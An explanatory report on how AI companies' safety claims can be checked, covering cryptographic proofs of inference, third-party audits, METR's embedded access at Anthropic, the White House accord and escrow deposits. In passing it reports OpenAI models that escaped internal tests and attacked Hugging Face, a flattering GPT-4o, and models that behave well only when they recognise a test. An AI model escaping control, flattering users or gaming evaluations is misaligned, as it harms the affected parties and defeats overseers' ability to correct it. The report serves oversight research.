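A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, similar to a hash. After answering a request, it commits to a record of the calculation's intermediate steps and answers mathematical checks at points it could not predict. False steps would almost certainly fail these checks. The customer can check the calculation without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

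Until recently, this was too slow to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic and its academic partners presented FlashProve on 2 November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU.

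*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from the same month, Song's and the one described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
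|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | 450 seconds per proof |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but the proof of this is incomplete for the fast version |
| What it checks | By default, one token | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point | A random sample of the work |

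A company can't afford to prove which model produced every answer, because that would multiply its computing bill by at least 72, but a regulator could check a random sample. Suppose the regulator picks one answer in 1,000, after customers have received them, and demands a proof for each one picked. Each proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the answer did, so the company's total GPU time rises by 7 to 9%. If the company secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, a random sample of 500 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one from that model. The regulator must choose the sample, because a company that knew in advance which answers would be checked could use the right model for only those requests.

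A missing proof is not currently strong evidence of cheating, but it would need to be for this approach to work. FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different words. Sable's version and the original Qwen2.5 model agree on the most likely token 86.3% of the time, so an honest company running the ordinary version would fail some checks. The company could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. Using whole numbers lowered two newer Qwen models' scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points.

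The proofs also guarantee less than the headlines suggested. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only that the next token given was the one the model rated most likely. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes between likely words, and an answer that the company cut short still passes the check. Sable checks all of this, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them entirely, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

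Song's design works with models as companies actually run them, and commits companies to the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing words as well as the weights. It checks random pieces of the work. If half the pieces are wrong, ten checks will all miss them about one time in 1,000. By default, a company can skip or falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose that limit to catch companies that switch to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the work wrong. The limit is poorly suited to checking safeguards, because changing the first few words of a refusal may be enough to turn it into an answer. Reducing it to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as many checks per proof.

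These proofs mostly don't cover filters either. Song's first version excludes separate classifiers, though a company could commit to each one as an additional model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that, for AI agents, existing proofs cover the language model's calculation but not the tools the provider runs alongside it. A provider could therefore use the right model and feed it invented search results.

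Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress. The protocol has machine-checked security proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Even so, the time needed to prove a very large model's answer has fallen from hours to seconds, so slowness is no longer a good reason to dismiss the idea.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

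These methods can confirm that a model is the one the company named, but not that it is safe. In April 2025, OpenAI could have published the hash of its overly flattering version of GPT-4o and proved that every answer came from it, and the model would still have flattered users. The evidence is most useful to people who have already tested the model, such as the outside evaluators Constantin mentions, who could confirm that customers receive the version they examined.

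A proof about one answer also can't rule out other models running elsewhere. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from internal tests, where there was no customer to ask for a proof. Showing that a company runs only approved models would require accounting for all of its chips, including any it rents or hasn't declared. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could contribute to such checks, and regulators could use them to confirm what a known set of chips is serving. Cryptography doesn't solve the separate problem of finding undeclared chips.

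A company's promises about its own decisions are even harder to check this way. A dated hash can show that a safety committee's minutes haven't changed since the day of the meeting, but not whether the members saw the worst test results or whether executives had already made the decision. To find that out, someone has to read the documents and question the people who were there, which is work for an independent auditor.

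## Independent audits and who controls them

An auditor can read a safety committee's minutes, question the people who attended, and compare their answers with what the company told the public. But auditors see only what the company allows, and they judge it against whatever standard their contract specifies. They may also want the company to hire them again the next year.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments of AI rely on published documents and on products anyone can use. Such assessments can find failures, but they can't reveal whether a company ran a test five times and published the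 best result.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company claims its filter blocks 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and hires an auditor to check. They first have to agree on the scope. The company proposes its consumer app, which leaves out the unfiltered version it sells to approved laboratories and the version its own staff use. They also need a standard, because the 95% figure means little until someone decides which requests count. If the company supplies the requests, it may already have trained the filter on them, so the auditor insists on writing new ones. The auditor also asks for access to the current filter and the record of changes to it, and for interviews with the company's engineers without a manager present.

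The auditor sends 500 requests in English and 500 in other languages. The filter blocks 480 of the English ones (96%) and 340 of the others (68%). The auditor finds that the claim is true for English but false overall, because the filter blocks only 82% of all the requests. The company replies that it meant only English. The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary. If the company writes the summary, it can truthfully say that the filter beat its target in English and leave out the overall result. To correct the fault, the company retrains the filter, and the auditor tests it again with requests the filter has not seen.

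A company could undermine such an audit at almost any step without lying. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement, and that an auditor who helped design the controls can't judge them objectively. As head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, Desai knows these problems well but also has a commercial interest in the remedy.

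Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A convenient way to do this would be to tie the 96% figure to a published hash of the filter the auditor tested. The finding would then lapse as soon as the company loaded a different filter.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can deserve very different amounts of trust even when they are honest, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The table's last column gives an invented example of a deception that could survive an audit at each level.

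| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | Status in January 2026 | A deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies, mostly about one system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers | The company shows the auditor a well-guarded model and uses an unguarded one internally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Executives agree on a false account and remove the documents that contradict it |
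| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | Several departments keep matching false records |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible | Only one too small to change the conclusions |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the inside of the model, the training process, the company's use of its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor who sees how a company used its chips might notice a large training run that doesn't match any model the company has disclosed. But to rule out a secret model, the auditor would have to know that the list of chips was complete, which nobody can yet establish reliably. This is partly why the highest level can't currently be achieved.

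Higher levels probably also require auditors to stay longer, because checking a statement takes more time than accepting it. Brundage and colleagues think audits should continue beyond a single visit, with periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance and safety culture), extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that can change daily.

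Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain work from its proposals. For now, though, the paper recommends for most frontier developers only what the best current assessments already provide, and it acknowledges that half of its scale can't yet be used.

### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy requires outside review of some of its Risk Reports, the regular accounts of its models' dangers that it introduced in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully assess whether they agree. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. The safety officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a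 report omits too much. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition applies, so executives can't always prevent one.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It is unclear whether the announcement triggers this duty, because the review rule applies to individual models and Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold.

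Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how those tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them, but an evaluator that earns 90% of its income from them might still qualify.

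The required review is mainly of a document, the Risk Report, which Anthropic gives reviewers with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, in which case none of them sees the whole report. Reviewers can object that the reasoning is weak, but the policy gives them no right to inspect the systems to check whether the report is accurate.

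The outside review may also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer decide what to do about the models before they send the report to the board and the Trust. The reviewers then receive it within a week and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will work towards having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust conduct their own.

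Reviewers can't block an Anthropic release, but they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also asks them to comment on whether its redactions are justified.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check focuses on procedure rather than outcomes. A reviewer examining the withdrawal of the pause commitment this way would mainly have asked whether the board approved the change and whether Anthropic published it on time.

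### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given one evaluator much more access than its policy requires. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let a team of outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of its conclusions.

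METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year. On 5 November it published its review of the section on automated research and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, conducted with greater access.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

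Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded, but they can't check most of its reasons. Anthropic's policy would probably class a Risk Report with gaps like these as significantly redacted, and outside review is supposed to compensate for such gaps. METR's assessment still helps, because readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of its own work. Anthropic said the redacted material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which lay behind a particular deletion.

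Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. This is consistent with METR's view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, but the order of events doesn't show that METR influenced the announcement.

Before the team arrived, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude housemates and romantic partners, but not friends or people who share a building. But METR's openness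 about the redactions suggests that these ties haven't kept it from reporting facts that Anthropic might prefer to play down.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but as SE Gyges argues, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which gives METR some protection but not much if a finding threatened a major release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

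### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its official title refers to "super intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the term here means AI in general. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's December announcement lists SpaceX, which Musk also runs, instead of xAI.

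Mascellino sets out the four commitments in the two-page text. First, companies should have internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company deals with the problems.

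The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a government task force started work in October with a 120-day time limit and told AI companies to report incidents. The task force met six AI companies on 3 December, and the White House then announced deadlines.

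| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

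The last item commits companies to very little. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" hold the meeting, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. Stan reports that the pledges were still voluntary as of 6 December.

The order of the deadlines also means that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. If the company used that month to get the auditor's advice on the standards, the auditor would partly be checking its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes.

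The accord has supporters outside the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. That defence is fair, since six competitors accepted outside assessment in principle without waiting for a law. Amodei said after the meeting that ways of addressing AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

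Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees. According to Duball, he told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Basu summarises the terms of the day's meetings as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that it is very hard for anyone from outside to get into such complex models. If that is true, the auditors the accord calls for will struggle to examine them.

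Other critics sell audits themselves, including Desai, who objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules for the profession and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Stricter qualifications would also help established firms keep out competitors, possibly including non-profits with better technical knowledge. But the gap these critics describe is real, and auditors are well placed to notice it.

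### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most detailed proposal from evaluators themselves is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks AI companies to choose evaluators they neither own nor govern and with whom they have no other significant business, and never to make payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Under its terms, evaluators could speak directly to the board, and companies could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' data. The letter also asks that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, keep their funding after an unwelcome finding, and have the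 same access as senior employees doing comparable work.

Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, but the condition on other business would exclude some of the firms best able to grow quickly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involved Claude, a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

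The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator. Factories with a high potential to pollute already had to submit yearly audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left this system in place for one of them.

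For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff returned to a random fifth of the sites to repeat the auditors' measurements. At that rate, an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten sites would have had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

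Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Auditors often recorded readings just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers to suit their clients. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

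The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction compared with how widely pollution varies between factories. Most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most. Better reporting therefore led factories to pollute less, although many probably still exceeded the limits.

The accord's arrangements look more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one.

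| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | The AI company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Not specified, presumably the AI company |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Nobody routinely | Independent staff, at a fifth of the sites | Nobody, under the announced terms |
| Who can penalise poor results | The state regulator | The state regulator | Nobody, under the accord itself |

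Some features of the experiment would transfer to AI fairly easily. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could draw each company's auditor from a list of qualified organisations. With only three organisations on the list, an auditor would have a one in three chance of getting the same client again, however favourable or critical its report had been. Companies could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest, but not just because they expected a critical report. Brundage and colleagues make related proposals, including standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

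Back-checks would work well for tests with definite results. A second team could repeat a fifth of the requests sent to a biological weapons filter and should get nearly the same numbers. They would work less well for judgements like METR's on the acceleration of research, because two honest teams might read the same evidence differently. A disagreement would show how uncertain the conclusion is, but not that either team had been dishonest.

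The largest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could penalise or even close the dirtiest plants, so they had reason to fear an accurate report. An accurate report to an AI company's board committee may have no such consequences. The experiment also made all its changes at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would improve honesty without central payment and back-checks. Its results support the whole package, in an industry where the state already required audits. Some US bills would require audits for AI.

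### An honest audit against a weak standard

Even a fully independent auditor can only report whether a company met the standard the auditor was asked to apply. An auditor could have honestly certified that a model lying 49% of the time met xAI's 50% limit, and customers might have taken the certificate to mean that the model was truthful. Similarly, in April 2025 an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran every required safety test on GPT-4o, even though none of them measured flattery.

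An audit needs rules for the auditor's conduct as well as requirements for the company. The evaluators' letter recommends AEF-1, a standard for the evaluator's work. A company could fully satisfy AEF-1 and still have a dangerous model if the evaluator, though honest and well informed, had only a weak safety requirement to apply. The table compares four options for who writes the standards.

| Who would write them | Current proposal or example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
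|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The accord's signatories meet to set standards | They know the systems best | They can choose limits they already meet |
| Evaluators | AEF-1 | They know how tests go wrong | Some depend on companies for access or income |
| The accounting profession | A joint offering that combines SOC 2, an examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents | Long experience with independence and quality control | Checking that controls exist is easier than judging a model's dangers |
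| A non-profit body whose standards need government approval | Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" | It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation | It would take time to create and could come under political pressure |

The accountants' offering comes from the AICPA, the main US accounting body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. Desai reports that it includes quarterly retesting, which is unusually frequent for an audit. AIUC's co-founder signed the evaluators' letter, so these groups already overlap.

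Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, but the body would otherwise work at the speed of a private organisation. It would also discipline bad auditors, which neither the accord nor the evaluators' letter provides for.

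Anthropic's safety policy takes a similar view. It suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Until then, it suggests, auditors and standards bodies might review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Anthropic currently decides for itself whether its arguments are good enough.

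Different bodies can write the safety requirements and the tests for them. A requirement such as "the model must not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon" can last for years, and a public body has the best claim to decide how much risk people should accept. The tests may be useless within months, and evaluators could revise them without waiting for official approval. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating those the company has chosen. Companies should still comment on drafts, because they will often be the first to notice that a test measures the wrong thing.

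### Confidentiality, expertise and delay

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public. A full account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and details of training methods would help rivals. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter version.

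These methods protect secrets but leave the public dependent on the auditor's word. To reduce that dependence, Anthropic could show a second evaluator the evidence it removed from METR's assessment and let that evaluator publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. Agreement would make METR's findings more credible, and disagreement would give readers reason for caution. The evaluators' letter likewise asks companies to let evaluators disclose how their conclusions differ.

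Expertise is scarcer. If each of the six signatories took on a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. That is a small number for such large companies, but these people must understand, for example, how a model might behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Many people with this expertise work for AI companies or used to, and they may still own shares or have close friends there. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. That would make auditors more independent but reduce their supply in the short term.

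Mixed teams would ease the shortage. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and might be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither group is qualified to assess everything. An accountant can check whether staff access to a model's weights matches the official list, which frees the machine learning expert to test the model. Anthropic has other candidates besides METR and Accenture. It also works with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked.

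Delay is a more serious objection when new models appear every few months. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If audits delayed each of a company's six releases a year by four weeks, the delays would total 24 weeks. The company might respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, each of which would be harder to check.

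Much of that delay is avoidable. A company's reporting channels, monitoring and protection of its weights don't change completely with every model, so an auditor can examine them between releases. Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training and prepare most of their questions before it is finished. In the example of six releases, if auditors could do three of the four weeks' work earlier, the yearly delay would fall to six weeks. Small updates could go ahead with automated checks alone.

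A longer delay would then mostly mean that the auditor had found a problem or the company had been slow to provide evidence. For now, a company is more likely to release a model before an audit is finished than to wait for it. Anthropic's policy lets reviewers comment after its executives have decided, and the White House accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

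## Escrow, deposits and contracts

An auditor who finds that an AI company has broken a promise can usually only report it. The finding has a more direct consequence if the company has already put something valuable in escrow, where a third party holds it and will release or keep it depending on what the auditor finds. A contract can also give someone outside the company the right to sue over a broken promise.

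### Ordinary software escrow

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the failure of a software supplier. Suppose a hospital schedules its operations with a program from a small vendor. The hospital has the program but not the source code needed to repair it, so if the vendor went bankrupt, nobody could fix the next fault. The vendor (the depositor) therefore gives a copy of the source code to an escrow agent, under an agreement that names the hospital as the beneficiary.

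The agent can verify the deposit in several ways. The cheapest is to confirm that the files are present and readable. A more thorough check is to build the program from the deposited code on a clean computer and compare the result with the version the hospital uses. Without the thorough check, the hospital may discover only after the bankruptcy that the code is three years old or lacks a vital component.

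The agreement also lists the conditions for release, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to provide support it owes. If the hospital believes one of them has been met, it notifies the agent, who notifies the vendor. The vendor then has a fixed period to object, perhaps ten working days. If it doesn't, the agent hands over the code, which the hospital may use only to maintain its own system. If it does object, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides.

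Escrow suits a hospital whose software vendor might go bankrupt, because bankruptcy is easy to prove and the code is what the hospital needs. Escrow is harder to apply to AI safety promises, because people dispute whether a company has broken them, and handing a dangerous model to the customer would make matters worse.

### What an AI company could deposit

| Deposit | Promise it could support | What the agent would do | Status |
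|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Let an investigator examine the copy | Ordinary software escrow could cover it; a proposal as a safety measure |
| The dated text of a policy | The company will follow the terms it announced | Produce the original in a dispute | Possible with existing services |
| An unredacted risk assessment | The public version is accurate | Give it to a regulator after a serious incident | Some outside reviewers already see such reports; conditional release is a proposal |
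| Money | Any promise with a clear test for breach | Pay it out if an independent judge finds a breach | Common in other industries; a proposal for AI safety promises |
| A key needed to run the model | The company won't deploy a model before its safeguards are ready | Release the key once an evaluator approves | Parts of the technology exist; the whole is a proposal |

In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, an escrow agent that held a dated copy of each release could have let an investigator run the disputed tests afterwards. To confirm that customers had received the same model, the investigator would still need one of the technical checks that tie a model file to the answers it produced.

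Depositing a policy in escrow is cheap and preserves the text if the company deletes it, which publishing a hash does not. Escrow adds little for a public policy with many readers, but it would add more for documents that outsiders have never seen, such as the internal rules that define a safety committee's powers.

Escrowing an unredacted risk assessment would help in cases like METR's assessment of Anthropic, where readers couldn't see most of the key evidence. An escrow agent could hold the full version and give it to a regulator after a serious incident, or to the public after three years. Executives might write more carefully if they knew that others would eventually read it. But they might also leave out their worst doubts, so an auditor would still need to interview staff.

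The mining industry already uses money deposits. US law requires coal companies to post a bond before they dig, and regulators release it as the companies restore the land. A company that goes bankrupt can't escape the cost of restoration entirely, because it has already posted the bond.

Holding part of a model's encryption key would give outsiders the most direct control. The company would encrypt a new model's weights and split the key among, say, five holders, any three of whom could rebuild it. If only two of the five worked for the company, it couldn't run the model without an outsider's agreement. The key-release scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched could provide part of the mechanism.

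But a company has the unencrypted weights while it trains a model, and it could keep a copy. The US government had a similar problem with Clipper, a chip it introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies held the keys for use with a warrant, but a year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow and keep the encryption. A deployment key also offers no protection against models still in testing, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

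### How large a deposit must be

Suppose a company would gain $500m by breaking a promise, and there is a 50% chance that someone establishes the breach. The company would lose half its deposit on average by breaking the promise, so the deposit must be more than $1bn for the expected loss to exceed the gain. In general, the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance that someone establishes the breach.

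Other penalties reduce the deposit needed. If a proven breach would also cost the company $300m in lost reputation, a deposit of just over $700m is enough, since the two together exceed $1bn.

A better check reduces the deposit needed, which lowers the cost to an honest company of tying up the money. In the table, the gain is still $500m, and the company earns 6 percentage points a year less on the deposit than it would by investing the money in its business.

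| Chance of establishing a breach | Deposit must exceed | Yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5bn | $300m |
| 25% | $2bn | $120m |
| 50% | $1bn | $60m |
| 80% | $625m | $38m |
| 95% | $526m | $32m |

If a company raised the chance from 50% to 80% by giving auditors more access, it would save about $22m a year. A deposit can therefore give an honest company a financial reason to make itself easier to inspect, which few other arrangements do.

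The judge may also wrongly find a breach when the company has kept its promise. If the chance of that is 5%, breaking the promise raises the company's chance of losing the deposit by only 45 percentage points, from 5% to 50%. The deposit must then exceed $500m divided by 0.45, or about $1.11bn, and an honest company would lose about $56m of that on average. Vague promises make both kinds of error more likely, so companies will reasonably refuse to put large sums behind them.

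The deposit has no effect if the company can amend its promise and take the money back. The agreement has to fix the wording of the promise and let the company recover the money only at the end of an agreed term, or when an outside body accepts a change. It also has to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. A charity named in advance would be a better choice than a rival or an auditor, who would have a strong reason to find a breach if they stood to collect $1bn.

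The gain from breaking a promise is the hardest number to estimate. If a company expected to gain $100bn by breaking its promise and reaching some capability before its rivals, and had a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $200bn to deter it. Deposits are more practical for promises with a limited cost, such as completing a set of tests before release, than for an indefinite pause during a race.

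### Who decides, and who guards the deposit

If an escrow agent had held $1bn of OpenAI's money during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it would not have known what to do with the money, because an agent's ordinary work would not qualify it to choose between the company's reading of its framework and the critics' reading. The parties would have to name a judge in advance and give that person access to the evidence.

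They would also have to agree what happens while the judge is deciding. An agent can hold money for six months until a ruling, but a model may be obsolete by then. If the agent withholds a deployment key until the ruling, the company loses sales even if it was right. If the agent releases the key at once, the ruling comes too late to prevent deployment. A standing panel with two weeks to decide would reduce both problems, but it would make more mistakes.

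Depositing a copy of a model's weights with an escrow agent gives thieves another copy to steal. The agent would need defences as good as the developer's, and RAND judges that even those wouldn't stop the most capable states. The developer could instead keep an encrypted copy and give the agent only the key. A thief would then have to break into two places, but the developer could destroy the file before an investigator asked for it.

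A frozen copy of a model also lacks later fixes. An escrow agent who had preserved the GPT-4o of late April 2025 would still have a model that flatters its users. An investigator needs that version, but a customer who received it after a dispute would have to fix it or find someone who could. An agreement meant to protect customers should therefore require the vendor to deposit its fixes along with the model.

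### What a contract adds

Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it. If an AI vendor's contract with a bank promises that its model has a certain safeguard, the bank can sue if the safeguard is missing. Other people harmed by the same failure usually can't, unless the parties meant the contract to benefit people like them. When a company only posts a safety framework on its website, there is often no other party who could sue for breach.

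The available remedy matters as much as the right to sue. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, describes the two main remedies. Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, but they cover only losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were "not unlikely". Specific performance is a court order to do what the contract says. Courts grant it at their discretion, usually when damages would be inadequate.

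Contract damages are a poor remedy for broken safety promises. A bank has no measurable loss when its vendor drops a filter against biological weapons. Even where the loss is clear, damages are designed to compensate the customer, not to deter the vendor. A vendor that has to pay the full loss only half the time pays half the loss on average, which is why the deposit in the example had to be twice the gain.

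The law may not let the parties make up the difference. English courts refuse to enforce a penalty clause, one whose burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party". US courts have a similar rule. If a company agreed to forfeit $1bn to a bank that had lost nothing, a court might well refuse to enforce the clause. A public body or safety charity could claim a stronger interest in the promise than a bank, though a court might not value that interest at $1bn. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring the deposit, as they did for coal mines.

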